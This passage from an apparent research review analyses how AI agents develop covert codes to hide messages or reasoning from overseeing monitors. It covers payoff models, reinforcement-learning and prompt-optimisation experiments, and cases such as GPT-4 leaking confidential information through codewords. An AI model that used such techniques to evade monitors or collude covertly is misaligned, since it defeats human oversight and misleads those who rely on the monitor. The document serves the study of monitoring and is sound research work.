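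The experimenters then added an overseer that penalised bias and any mention of a particular university or company. The models changed their wording to avoid the penalty, but neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor the stronger GPT-4 managed to pass on the university covertly, even though a single bit would have been enough. Motwani and colleagues conclude that these models lacked the ability, and they give no success rates. Another explanation is that the models may have had little to gain from a code. As they describe it, the pair was rewarded for agreeing, and two agents that can talk can agree openly on either applicant without mentioning a university.

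The better-known experiment is *Hidden in Plain Text* by Mathew and colleagues, described here second-hand from papers that cite it. Dineen and colleagues write that collusion emerged instrumentally, which means the experiment used a task reward. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) attributes the collusion to misspecified rewards, which fail to capture what the designer wanted, and adds that the collusion can survive paraphrasing. Schulz and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of hidden messages emerging from reinforcement learning against a monitor.

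Denamganaï gives the only figure in these accounts. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, receivers still decoded one-bit messages more than 90% of the time when the code had developed under paraphrasing. None of these papers gives the results for candidate screening, so those results remain unchecked, including how often a code appeared and whether it disappeared when the labels were unbiased.

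### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B. The label is "accept" for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and nothing else in an application predicts it. A receiver with no information about an applicant's group is right 50% of the time. If it has that information, it can accept everyone in A and reject everyone in B, and be right 80% of the time.

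A correct decision adds 1 to the pair's reward. A flag from the overseer subtracts 1, but the summary still reaches the receiver. The overseer flags 2% of ordinary reports by mistake, 95% of summaries that mention the group openly and 10% of summaries that contain a code. The average reward is the receiver's accuracy minus the flag rate, which is $0.50 - 0.02 = 0.48$ for an ordinary report, $0.80 - 0.95 = -0.15$ for an open mention and $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$ for a working code.

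The table compares these payoffs with what the same messages would earn if the experimenter removed either the penalty or the bias.

| Message | Biased labels, penalty of 1 | Biased labels, no penalty | Unbiased labels, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Open mention of the group | −0.15 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| Working code | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The sender and receiver have a reason to communicate the group in code only when the labels are biased and the overseer penalises disclosure. Without a penalty, mentioning the group openly earns as much reward as using a code, and the pair doesn't have to agree on a convention. With unbiased labels, knowing the group doesn't improve the decision, so a code only attracts extra flags. Removing the bias from the labels therefore removes the incentive, even if the models and the overseer don't change.

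### The cost of a half-formed code

The payoff of 0.70 assumes that the receiver already reads the code perfectly. Suppose instead that it reads the group correctly with probability $a$. Its decision then matches the label 80% of the time when it has read the group correctly and 20% of the time when it has not. The average payoff is

$$0.8a + 0.2(1 - a) - 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.6a$$

Before the receiver has learned anything, $a = 0.5$ and the pair earns 0.40, which is less than the 0.48 for an ordinary report. The code continues to earn less than an ordinary report until the receiver reads about 63% of messages correctly ($a = 0.38/0.6$).

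The size of this gap depends on the bias, the penalty and the overseer. Let $p$ be the share of labels that match the attribute, $P$ the penalty and $d$ the amount by which the flag rate for coded messages exceeds the rate for ordinary ones. A partly learned code improves accuracy by $(2p - 1)(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$ and costs $Pd$ in extra penalties. The two are equal at

$$a^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{Pd}{2p - 1}$$

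With the numbers above, this is $0.5 + 0.08/0.6$, or about 0.63 again. If only 60% of the labels matched the attribute, the receiver would have to read 90% of messages correctly for the code to yield as much reward as an ordinary report. If fewer than 58% matched, even a perfect code would yield less.

Raising the penalty to 2 moves the threshold to 0.77, and at 3.75 even a perfect code only breaks even. Below a penalty of about 0.32, an open mention already beats an ordinary report, and the pair can make one without any practice. By this arithmetic, a code is the only way to gain from the payload when the penalty is between about 0.32 and 3.75, although models may not respond to penalties this neatly.

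Payload and difference rewards don't necessarily create such a gap. Under a difference reward, if the overseer stays at chance, the pair gains as soon as the receiver does slightly better than guessing. The incident game has no extra penalty for a blocked summary, so any improvement in the receiver's accuracy raises the score as long as coded summaries pass as often as ordinary ones. This is one reason to expect codes to appear more readily in the incident game than in candidate screening.

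For the sender, the gap is much like the pooling equilibria that Skyrms describes. While the receiver ignores the wording, a sender that starts to vary it gains no accuracy and attracts more flags. But if a half-formed code looks no more suspicious than ordinary text, $d$ is zero and there is no gap. The two models may also start with shared expectations, as the models did about the weather sentences of Dineen and colleagues. When the sender followed the shared order, fresh receivers identified every payload without practice, so a pair like that would begin well above 0.63.

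Random variation in the rewards can also help a pair develop a working code. The rewards in the example are so noisy that the agents would need about 380 rounds with each kind of message before the difference between 0.40 and 0.48 reached twice its standard error. A pair that experiments for fewer rounds may keep a losing code long enough for it to start working, or it may abandon a code that was about to start working.

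A screening experiment that ends without a code is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter has worked out the payoffs beforehand. The pair may have had nothing to gain from a code, or it may have failed to find one that worked. Giving the pair a working code would help to distinguish these cases. If the reward rises and the pair keeps using the code, the pair had an incentive to use one but had trouble finding it.

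### Is the fault in the reward or in the agents?

Motwani and colleagues argue that optimising a badly specified objective can be enough to produce secret collusion, even without any intention to deceive. Experimenters can test this in candidate screening by replacing the biased labels with unbiased ones and keeping the models, the instructions and the overseer the same. If the attribute reaches the receiver covertly only when the labels are biased, then the bias in the reward produced the code.

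If the attribute still gets through with unbiased labels, something other than biased labels must be the cause. The careers of the two groups may differ, so that even an honest summary reveals the group, or the models may have learned a preference for one group in earlier training. The description of the hiring experiment by Motwani and colleagues includes no comparison with unbiased labels.

Even when the reward causes a code, the agents can still be at fault. The sender has an instruction not to reveal the attribute, and a more reliable agent might follow it and accept the lower score. Testing this requires holding the reward fixed and changing the model. Dineen and colleagues did so for the sender in the incident game, where Sol and Terra succeeded consistently and Opus only sometimes. With Luna, another OpenAI model, as the sender, the receiver stayed near chance. All four had the same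 reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the results.

This comparison doesn't show whether the models differed in their willingness to signal or in their ability. Luna's summaries usually passed the monitor, but the receiver found no signal in them. Luna may have been obeying its instruction, or it may have been unable to establish a code. Dineen and colleagues suggest that the more successful models may have crossed a capability threshold. Telling Luna that it was free to signal would be a more direct test, since its results should improve if it had only been obeying.

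Some hidden signalling may not depend on the experiment's reward. In another test by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 played a financial adviser that held confidential information about companies and was told not to share it. No score depended on what it said. It refused to reveal anything until the prompt included a set of codewords that supposedly only it and the user knew, which it then used to hint at the information. When the prompt also gave the overseer the codewords, GPT-4 withheld the information.

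Motwani and colleagues take this to mean that the model colludes only when it expects not to be caught, and they suspect this comes from its training to be useful. Their transcripts make that interpretation doubtful. GPT-4 also used the codewords when the prompt mentioned no overseer, and even when it was not told to keep the information secret. It may simply have been copying vocabulary from the prompt. The published tables also show only one conversation for each condition.

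### How closely does a biased reward resemble real training?

An employer is unlikely to reward discrimination on purpose, but it could do so by accident if it trained a system to reproduce past decisions. The penalty also has counterparts in practice. Skaf and colleagues argue that customers and regulators give developers reasons to train away the appearance of harmful intent in a model's reasoning. They also note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has rewarded coherence in intermediate reasoning steps as well as correct final answers. They worry that a model might learn to hide something harmless under such pressure and later use the skill when more is at stake. So far they have shown only that a model extended its substitutions to names that were not in its training data.

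Schulz and colleagues accept that earlier demonstrations of hidden messages and encoded reasoning used conditions similar to real training. But they say nobody has yet observed fully hidden reasoning in a production model, possibly in part because current training puts little direct pressure on what models write in their reasoning. They present their own results as an upper bound on what models can learn, not as an estimate of how likely models are to do this in deployment. The same caution applies to candidate screening with deliberately biased labels.

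The worked example makes the incentive unusually strong, because only the protected attribute predicts the label. In real applications, qualifications and experience would predict much of it. Suppose an ordinary report already lets the receiver be right 75% of the time, and the attribute raises this to 80%. With the same flag rates and penalty, the reward is 0.73 for the ordinary report and 0.70 for a perfect code, so the code isn't worth sending even though the labels are still biased. The incentive depends on how much the attribute improves the receiver's accuracy beyond what the sender may say openly, so an experimenter would have to measure this before drawing conclusions about real hiring.

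Real employers can also look at who gets accepted. If the code works, the receiver in the example accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B. An overseer that compared acceptance rates would notice this without reading the summaries. If it penalised the difference, it could remove the reward for using the code without finding out how the code worked.

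## What happens when reinforcement learning changes the models' weights?

Even when using a code would increase reward, the sender and the receiver still have to find one. Gradient-based reinforcement learning works well for teaching a model to use a code it has been given, but getting two models to develop their own code is harder, because neither has much to learn from until the other starts to change.

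### The training loop

*Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020) describes the training loop for two small networks that play the referential game. The sender's network takes the target as input and assigns a probability to every possible message, and the computer draws one message from these probabilities. The receiver's network compares the message with each candidate image and assigns each image a probability, which determines its choice. The reward then makes both the message and the choice more or less likely.

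With REINFORCE, the sender's weights $\theta$ change after each round by this rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid y)$$

The last term is the direction in which moving the weights makes message $m$ more probable for payload $y$. The weights move in that direction if the reward $r$ is above a baseline $b$, such as the recent average reward, and in the opposite direction if it is below. $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The receiver's weights change by the same rule, with its guess in place of the message.

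Suppose there are four payloads and the receiver guesses at random, so the baseline is 0.25. A right guess then pushes the weights one way with a strength of 0.75, and a wrong guess pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.25. Three guesses in four are wrong, so the pushes cancel on average. As long as the receiver keeps guessing at random, no message becomes more likely relative to the others except by chance.

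A language model's message may contain dozens of words, and each update raises or lowers the probability of all of them together. It takes many updates to separate the words that helped from those that happened to be there. Schulz and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. Each training step in their runs used 16 answers to each of four prompts. If all 16 answers to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

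### Why a code is hard to discover

The difficulty already appears in a game with two equally likely payloads and two messages, A and B. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that the sender writes A for payload 1 minus the probability that it writes A for payload 2. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the receiver guesses payload 1 on reading A minus the probability that it guesses payload 1 on reading B. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and either is zero if that player's choice does not depend on what it sees. The pair's expected accuracy works out as

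$$J = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma\rho}{2}$$

A small increase in $\sigma$ raises accuracy in proportion to $\rho$. If the receiver ignores the message, $\rho$ is zero and the sender gains nothing by changing. Likewise, the receiver gains nothing by changing if the sender's messages don't depend on the payload. Two untrained players start with both numbers close to zero, so each gains almost nothing from a small change, even when there is no penalty for a half-formed code.

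If $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, accuracy is 50.5%, which would take about 40,000 rounds to stand two standard errors above guessing. Doubling one of them raises accuracy to 51%, and doubling both raises it to 52%. Each improvement speeds up the next, so training tends to show a long flat stretch followed by a fast rise. Which code the pair ends up with depends on chance. If the two numbers start with opposite signs, the updates pull each towards the sign of the other, and both usually end up with the sign of the one that started further from zero.

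*Emergent Communication* (2022) shows that the loss in such games splits into two parts. When the receiver's score is the log-probability it gave to the true payload, the split is

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log q^R(s \mid m) = H(s \mid m) + \mathbb{E}_m\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,q^R(\cdot \mid m)\big)$$

Here $q^*$ is what an ideal reader who knew how the sender chooses messages would believe after reading $m$. The first term, the information loss, is that reader's remaining uncertainty, and only the sender can reduce it. The second, the co-adaptation loss, is the distance between the ideal reader's beliefs and the receiver's. These terms play much the same roles as the ideal accuracy $V$ and the shortfall $V - J$. If the sender starts to use a more informative message that the receiver has not yet learned to read, the first term can fall while the second rises.

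Many algorithms save effort by storing old rounds and training on them again, which makes this worse because an old message reflects what the sender meant at the time. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, Ahilan and Dayan (2020) tried replacing the old message with the one the sender would send now whenever the receiver trained on a stored round. In one of their games, the receiver had to move to one of five coloured landmarks, and only the sender could see which colour was the target. Pairs reliably reached about four of the five targets without the correction and reached all five more often with it, with many runs improving suddenly. Ahilan and Dayan suspect that the sender sometimes finds a better message by accident and then unlearns it, unless the receiver learns it quickly enough to reward it.

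Pairs of agents that adapt to each other can drift away from ordinary usage, which Denamganaï describes as the benign version of a private convention. According to *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), jointly trained codes need a shared reward and dedicated training, and other agents often cannot use them.

### Small networks against an eavesdropper

The first well-known experiment with all three roles avoided the discovery problem by making the messages continuous. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropping overseer from random starting weights. The sender had to convey 16 random bits to the receiver. The two shared a new 16-bit key each round, and the overseer saw only the message.

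The message was a row of 16 numbers between −1 and 1, so the gradient could pass from the receiver's error straight through the message into the sender's weights. Each update therefore showed how every number in the message should have been different, whereas REINFORCE would have supplied only a score. This makes it much easier for the sender and receiver to discover a signal together, but gradients can't pass through messages made of words in the same way.

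If $e_R$ and $e_O$ are the numbers of bits that the receiver and the overseer get wrong out of $N$, the loss that the pair tried to minimise was roughly

$$e_R + \left(\frac{N/2 - e_O}{N/2}\right)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the overseer gets half the bits wrong, as it would by guessing. Abadi and Andersen didn't reward the pair for making the overseer get every bit wrong, because the overseer could then flip its answers and get every bit right.

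Training alternated between the sender and receiver, as a pair, and the overseer, which got twice as many updates. In one successful run, the receiver and the overseer both improved at first. Around step 10,000 the pair began to prevent the overseer from reading its messages, and by step 15,000 it had largely succeeded. Abadi and Andersen then replaced the overseer with new ones trained from scratch against the finished code, because the code might have worked only against the overseer used in training.

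Out of 20 runs with the same settings, six failed in the first phase. In another four, a new overseer got fewer than six of the 16 bits wrong on average, compared with eight for guessing. The other ten succeeded, but the success rate fell to a third when each update used fewer examples. Even the successful runs leaked a little, because the threshold allowed the overseer to recover up to ten bits.

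Secrecy depended largely on the sender and receiver sharing a key. In a second version, only the receiver had a secret key, and both the sender and the overseer saw a public key derived from it. Most of these runs produced no lasting secrecy, and a retrained overseer often read the messages nearly as well as the receiver. In one run, the messages stayed protected against five new overseers, but the protection disappeared when the sender and receiver trained further.

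The pair could also learn what to conceal. In another experiment, the sender had to publish an estimate of one quantity without revealing a second, correlated quantity, and send the receiver enough encrypted information to improve the estimate. By the end, the overseer could guess the protected quantity no better than a network that knew only its overall distribution. Similarly, an honest summary of a job applicant may give away a protected attribute. But in all these experiments, the messages were free to look like ciphertext, so the networks learned to keep information secret without having to hide that they were exchanging secret messages.

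### Beating the overseer without a code

Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced the Covert Communication task, which uses discrete messages, in 2017. The sender and receiver again share a key that changes in every game, and an adversary reads the messages without the key. The pair's reward depends on the difference between the receiver's accuracy and the adversary's. In the version that Ahilan and Dayan used, a pair whose receiver is always right earns 0.5 on average if the adversary guesses at random, and 1 if the adversary is always wrong.

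When the pair trained with corrected messages and the adversary didn't, the pair earned more than it would have against an opponent that guessed at random. It did this without using the key, because the sender had learned messages that helped the receiver and misled the adversary, and it changed them faster than the adversary could adjust. Ahilan and Dayan then removed the key. The pair's reward fell to zero with ordinary training on both sides, but remained high when the pair trained with the correction.

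The adversary was making the mistake that Abadi and Andersen designed their loss not to reward, and a new adversary trained against a fixed sender could presumably have exploited it. A high difference reward can therefore result from an overseer that learns slowly. It is evidence of a secret code only if new overseers also fail to read the messages.

In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) added an adversary to the referential game. The sender and receiver had to identify a target without revealing it to the adversary, and they developed covert signalling when extra training time or shared knowledge gave them an advantage over it. Training against the adversary also led the pair to use fewer messages, each with more meanings. This would make sense as a defence, because an outsider learns less from a message with several meanings, though the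 receiver also has to do more to interpret it.

In all these games, the successful pairs had some advantage over the overseer, whether a key, shared knowledge, more training or a better way of learning from old rounds. None of the networks began with a language, so they could use any symbol for anything, and no one expected their messages to make sense to a human reader.

### A pretrained language model with two listeners

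In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) started with a model that could already write English. The sender described an image in a short caption, and two listeners each tried to pick the image out of four. The second listener saw the images blurred, cropped or without colour. The sender's reward was the first listener's result minus the second's, so the sender did best when only the first listener was right.

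Singh and colleagues kept both listeners fixed and trained only a small adapter that passes image information to the sender's language model. The sender and the first listener didn't have to discover a code together, because the listener already understood English and the sender only had to learn which English words worked. They chose this design partly to prevent drift, and the captions stayed mostly readable.

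The sender adapted its captions to each pair of listeners. It described objects outside the top right of the image when the second listener saw only that part, and named colours when the second listener saw no colour. On pictures of clothing, the share of captions with a colour word rose from 56% to 100%, and the gap between the listeners' accuracies grew from 9 to 42 percentage points. On ordinary photographs, the share rose from 3% to 99% and the gap from almost nothing to 16 points. Prompting the sender to name colours produced much smaller gaps, at most 17 points on clothing and 2 on photographs.

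On the photographs, the sender tried various strategies for nearly 20,000 training iterations, then abruptly switched to describing colours almost exclusively. Both listeners then did far worse than at the start, since "red and white" is a poor description of a cyclist. The reward depended only on the difference between the two listeners' accuracy, so it did not reward the first listener's accuracy in itself.

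When Singh and colleagues removed the second listener and rewarded the sender for a single listener's accuracy, it didn't learn to use colours to tell the photographs apart. The experiment therefore shows that a difference reward can change how a pretrained model writes, without any examples of what to write. It doesn't show that the model developed a hidden code, because the captions used words in their ordinary sense and an overseer with colour vision could have understood them as easily as the first listener did.

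### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

Schulz and colleagues trained much larger language models to write text that looked innocent to a monitor. Their main finding is that hiding a given message is far easier than hiding a calculation. They compared three skills. In steganographic messaging, the model hides a list of given values in an answer to an unrelated question. In encoded reasoning, it works through a calculation in an illegible notation without disguising it as innocent text. In steganographic reasoning, which combines the two, it must carry out the calculation inside text that seems to be about something else.

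In most of the reinforcement learning runs, the calculation tracked a value that started at 0, and each instruction either kept it or flipped it between 0 and 1. For example, the instructions flip, flip, keep, flip, keep give the values 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The model had to record all of these values in its answer to a mathematics question, using a code described in the prompt. A program decoded the answer. GPT-5-mini, the monitor, gave the answer a suspicion score $s$ from 1 to 10 without knowing the code.

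The reward combined both results. Let $a$ be the share of values the program decoded correctly and $f$ be 1 if the answer had the required format and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R = 0.1f + a\left(1 - (1 - c)\,\frac{s - 1}{9}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the share of the decoding score that remains when suspicion is highest, and it was 0.1 in these runs. A perfectly encoded answer earned 1.1 if it raised no suspicion and 0.2 if it was as suspicious as possible.

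Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, learned encoded reasoning almost at once. It learned to hide a given message in about 100 training steps, or roughly 6,400 answers, but its progress on hidden reasoning stalled. At the last evaluation, at step 760, it recorded 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The first value was always right, but from the third onwards the model was close to chance. Getting two values right and guessing the other three would average 70%, so almost all of the model's gain over guessing came from the first two values.

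The monitor probably doesn't explain this difficulty, which also appeared in training without one. The hidden-reasoning run began with an average suspicion of 6.2. A perfect encoding with that score earns 0.58, slightly less than the 0.60 for plain text that matches half the values by luck, so the reward at first favoured cleaning up the text over encoding anything. However, the run reached the minimum suspicion early in training and still made little progress in the hundreds of steps that followed. Schulz and colleagues also point out that the messaging run succeeded under the same penalty, though the comparison isn't quite even because that run began with a suspicion of only 2.6.

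Schulz and colleagues hypothesize that the model has too much to do at once, though their experiments were not designed to test this. To write the next piece of text, it has to read back its last hidden value, work out the new one, encode it and continue a sensible answer to the other question. Each of the two simpler skills requires only part of this work.

### Supervised training

When reinforcement learning fails, the model may be incapable of the task, or it may never have produced a good answer for the reward to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning distinguishes between these explanations because the model no longer has to find a good answer itself. The experimenters write answers with the values correctly encoded and train the model to reproduce them.

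Schulz and colleagues did this with six models and two calculations: keeping a running sum with three possible values, and tracking which of five cups hid a ball as the cups moved. The table gives the number of training steps before a model encoded 95% of the values correctly or, if it never reached 95%, the length of the run and the final accuracy.

| Model | Running sum: message | Running sum: hidden reasoning | Five cups: message | Five cups: hidden reasoning |
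|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Every model learned to hide a message. Hidden reasoning succeeded in six of the 11 combinations and took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging. Size didn't guarantee success. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, stayed near the one-third expected from guessing, although its hidden-reasoning run was only twice as long as its messaging run. Inkling-Small learned both calculations, Nemotron-3-Super learned both more slowly, and Lightning-30B learned neither. No other model was consistently good or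 bad at hidden reasoning.

Qwen's long training run on the running sum also shows that a short run can be misleading. Until step 4,300, it got no full sequence of nine values right, and until about step 9,500 it got fewer than 10% right. Within about 900 more steps, it was getting more than 90% right. An experimenter who stopped at step 9,000 would have seen the share of correct individual values rise slowly, but almost no fully correct sequences.

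The model might have produced a correct sequence of hidden values without using them, by doing the calculation silently and writing down the results afterwards, which would only be messaging. To test this, the team changed one value in the model's own text and let it continue. After supervised training on the running sum, Qwen carried an error in the first position into only 2.5% of the later values, but it carried an error in the fifth position or later into 80% to 95% of them. The model could apparently work out the first three or four steps silently, but beyond that it depended on what it had written. The failed runs also got only about that far.

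The test gave less clear results for some other models. After the same kind of training, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the true values more often than it followed the error. Whether a model uses the written values therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Schulz and colleagues also tested models without training them, by putting a description of the code and a few worked examples in the prompt. This is in-context learning, but not in-context reinforcement learning, because the models received no reward and had no record of their own attempts. Several of the eight models could hide a message accurately without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, encoded 87% of the values with a suspicion score of 1.2. For hidden reasoning, the models were either accurate or inconspicuous, but almost never both.

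GPT-5.5 could hide messages without any examples, and a few examples made it better at encoded reasoning. More examples didn't help it with hidden reasoning. On the five-cup task, no model that hid its reasoning did better than when it answered immediately. Most of these tests excluded Claude models because they often refused to take part, so their results would have been a poor measure of their ability.

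In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 did 3.5 percentage points better on a tracking task when told to encode its reasoning subtly. OpenAI has since retired that model, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of similar ability. Two improved. The encoding instructions also restated the task, which alone raised accuracy in six of the seven models, but the two still did about four to five points better than with prompts containing the same restatement. Their texts, however, contained no usable record of the calculation. The team suspects that trying to encode one step per sentence made the models work more methodically, even though they weren't using the code.

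### A task full of arbitrary choices

Hidden reasoning became easy when the visible task left the model many choices that didn't matter. In the packing puzzle, the model had to list several random selections of items and pick the best one. Since the selections were meant to be arbitrary, the model could record hidden values in them without making the answer worse.

When rewarded for every encoded step, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mastered the code after only about 1,280 answers, and its average suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. GPT-5.5 learned the code from the worked examples alone. It recorded all 24 values of a longer calculation correctly and got 92% of the final results right, compared with 46% when it answered without written steps. The accuracy of the other eight models tested on the puzzle drifted towards chance. When Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value after reinforcement learning,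 the two successful models carried the error into 84% and 71% of the later values, which is good evidence that they were using what they had written.

One of those two was the 397-billion-parameter model that had learned the code from a reward for the final result alone. It hid the code less well than the smaller model with the richer reward. Its suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was still around 4 when training ended after 40 steps, above the limit of 3 that the team used elsewhere in the experiment to count a text as covert. The score was still falling, though, so longer training might have brought it within that limit. The smaller model failed under the same reward, but it also trained for only 40 steps. It had improved suddenly late in supervised training, so it might have learned the code here too with more steps.

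AI agents make many similar choices in their work. Schulz and colleagues mention variable names in a program, which can vary widely without affecting what the program does, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices.

### How much the experimenters supplied

Schulz and colleagues asked the models for the hidden behaviour or trained them directly to produce it, and in the main runs they supplied both the code and the decoder. The successes are therefore weaker evidence about emergent codes than they may appear. Because the failures occurred despite this help, they are stronger evidence that hidden reasoning is difficult.

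They relaxed one of these conditions by letting Qwen design its own code. Qwen wrote down a scheme and applied it, and a fresh copy of the model, given the written description, tried to read the values back. Hidden messages reached 99% accuracy within 140 steps, while hidden reasoning stayed between 54% and 59% until the run ended, so a poorly chosen code probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failure. This is also the closest any of the runs came to a sender and a receiver. But because the reader had the description, the two didn't have to converge on a convention through trial and error, which is very slow according to the arithmetic of $\sigma$ and $\rho$.

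For sender-receiver experiments, the results on messages matter more than those on reasoning, because a sender that already knows which connection is malicious has no calculation to hide. Current models can evidently write the payload into ordinary text, so if two models fail to develop a code under gradient training, the more likely obstacle is agreeing on one, which none of these runs tests.

The monitor was also easier to evade because it looked for material that seemed out of place and had no information about the code. Schulz and colleagues say that a monitor with a description of the scheme could have decoded most of their texts directly. Their monitor also wasn't updated during training, unlike the overseer of Abadi and Andersen.

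Another reason for caution is that the team shows only one reinforcement learning run for each condition, whereas half of Abadi and Andersen's 20 runs failed under identical settings. A single stalled run could be due to chance, although the same pattern appeared with different codes and different ways of training. The models in these runs were also much less capable than the best available. The team could not afford larger runs, and Schulz and colleagues would like safety teams at the leading AI companies to try the same training on their own models.

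## Can a code form when the models' weights never change?

Two language models can come to use the same code without any training, using only what is in their prompts. Schulz and colleagues supplied the code through worked examples in the prompts, but in the experiments below the models start without one.

Learning in context avoids part of the difficulty of gradient training, where the updates from random guesses largely cancel out. A model that reads a record of past rounds can drop a guess after one failure and adopt another after one success. How soon the models reach a shared code depends on which models read the record and what it contains.

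### An outside learner or two separate histories

Experimenters have used two designs. In one, an outside learner, usually another language model, reads a batch of past rounds with their results and rewrites the sender's and receiver's instructions. In the other, the instructions stay the same, and each agent has to work out what to do next from its own history.

An outside learner that writes the instructions for both agents can choose the code by itself. With four payloads and four messages, it can pick any of the 24 one-to-one codes, then tell the sender to use it and the receiver how to read it. If both agents comply, they will be right every time from the next round on. If each agent instead picked a code at random, they would pick the same one an average of once in 24 tries. They would agree on an average of one payload in four, which is no better than guessing. A learner that sees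 both sides of a round can also tell whether a failure came from the sender's message or the receiver's reading of it, which neither agent can do from its own history.

Dineen and colleagues, describing the experiment by Mathew and colleagues second-hand, mention "separate learner models". The phrase could mean that one learner served both agents or that each agent had its own. If each had its own, the two sides would still have had to converge on a code, though labelled results would have helped.

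*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) tested a version with two isolated learners. The sender, GLM-5, saw a string of letters and described it in a short message made of two other letters. The receiver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to pick the string from a list. The experimenters told both models to communicate, and there was no overseer. Each agent had its own optimiser, which never saw the other agent's instructions.

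The optimisers used a method from *GEPA* (2025). Another language model reads an agent's current instructions and a record of what the agent did and how it scored, then proposes replacements. The method tests the new instructions on a small batch of cases and, if they do better than the old ones, on a larger set.

In the easier of two games, the messages were long enough to encode each letter separately. After 1,200 rounds, including those the optimisers used for testing, the receiver identified 90.6% of strings that had never come up in play. Guessing would have identified 12.5%, and a reader who noticed only repeated letters would have identified 58.9%. The two optimisers had written the same code into both sets of instructions without seeing each other's work.

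In the harder game, the messages were too short for this, and only a code for the whole string would fit. Accuracy reached 11.2%, compared with 5% for guessing. Anand and colleagues then replayed some rounds and gave the receiver the sender's rule. Its accuracy rose from 6.0% to 96.8%, so it could use the code and had failed only to work it out. An outside learner controlling both agents could have given the receiver the rule at once.

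The receiver had too few successes to learn from. It chose among 20 candidates and was right in only 30 of the 471 rounds of ordinary play. Its prompt showed the last 19 rounds, which contained 1.17 successes on average. Identifying the rule usually takes about three, even for a reader who knows what type of rule to look for. The sender's problem was that its optimiser sometimes kept instructions that gave several strings the same message, because those instructions had earned rewards through lucky guesses.

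Anand and colleagues changed the setup by penalising the sender's optimiser for reused messages, keeping successes in the receiver's prompt for longer, and optimising the sender before the receiver. The sender settled on a consistent rule in four of seven attempts. With a settled sender, one of ten runs produced the full code, with 87.8% accuracy, while the other nine averaged 14.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the new instructions in these runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the receiver's instructions instead, all four runs succeeded.

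### Learning by elimination

Without an outside learner, the receiver has to work out the code from its own guesses. Dineen and colleagues describe a very simple method they call independent trial and error. Suppose the sender has a fixed code and uses one particular sentence whenever the payload is 2. After each guess, the receiver learns only whether it was right.

When the sentence first arrives, the receiver picks one of the four payloads at random and is right 25% of the time. If it was right, it gives the same answer from then on. If it was wrong, it crosses that payload off for this sentence and next time picks one of the remaining three. Its chance of being right on the sentence's second use is therefore

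$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

On the third use, the chance is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4}$. On the fourth use, the receiver is certain to be right, because three wrong guesses leave only one payload. With $K$ payloads, accuracy on the $n$th use of a message is $n/K$ until it reaches 100%.

Some sentences come up sooner than others, so accuracy across all four sentences rises more gradually. It averages 49.9% after four rounds, 71.4% after eight and 98.8% after 24. A receiver that knows the code is one-to-one can learn faster, because confirming one sentence's payload rules out that payload for the others. Dineen and colleagues calculate that a receiver that always picks the payload supported by the most remaining codes reaches 71.1% after four rounds and 96.9% after eight.

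If the experimenter reveals the right answer after every round, the receiver needs to see each sentence only once. It is right 25% of the time when a sentence first appears and always right after that. By the same arithmetic, its average accuracy after eight rounds is about 92%, even if it treats each sentence separately.

These figures depend on the sender never changing its code. If the sender switches sentences after a failure, a payload that the receiver has ruled out may become the right answer. The figures also depend on sentences being repeated. A sender that chose evenly among a trillion possible sentences would almost never repeat one, and the receiver would stay at 25%. So when the sender writes freely, the pair can do better only if the sender keeps to a limited range of wordings or the receiver recognises what different wordings have in common.

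### Choosing among ready-made sentences

In the sentence-choosing game of Dineen and colleagues, the receiver knows less than the elimination rule assumes. Its instructions are to read a report and a summary and select an action, and they don't mention a private value. The sender's instructions describe the private value as confidential. Neither agent knows how the team scores, so the two must discover that the choice of sentence matters before they can agree on what each sentence means. The computer also shuffles the list of sentences every round, so a sender that always picks the same position will send different sentences.

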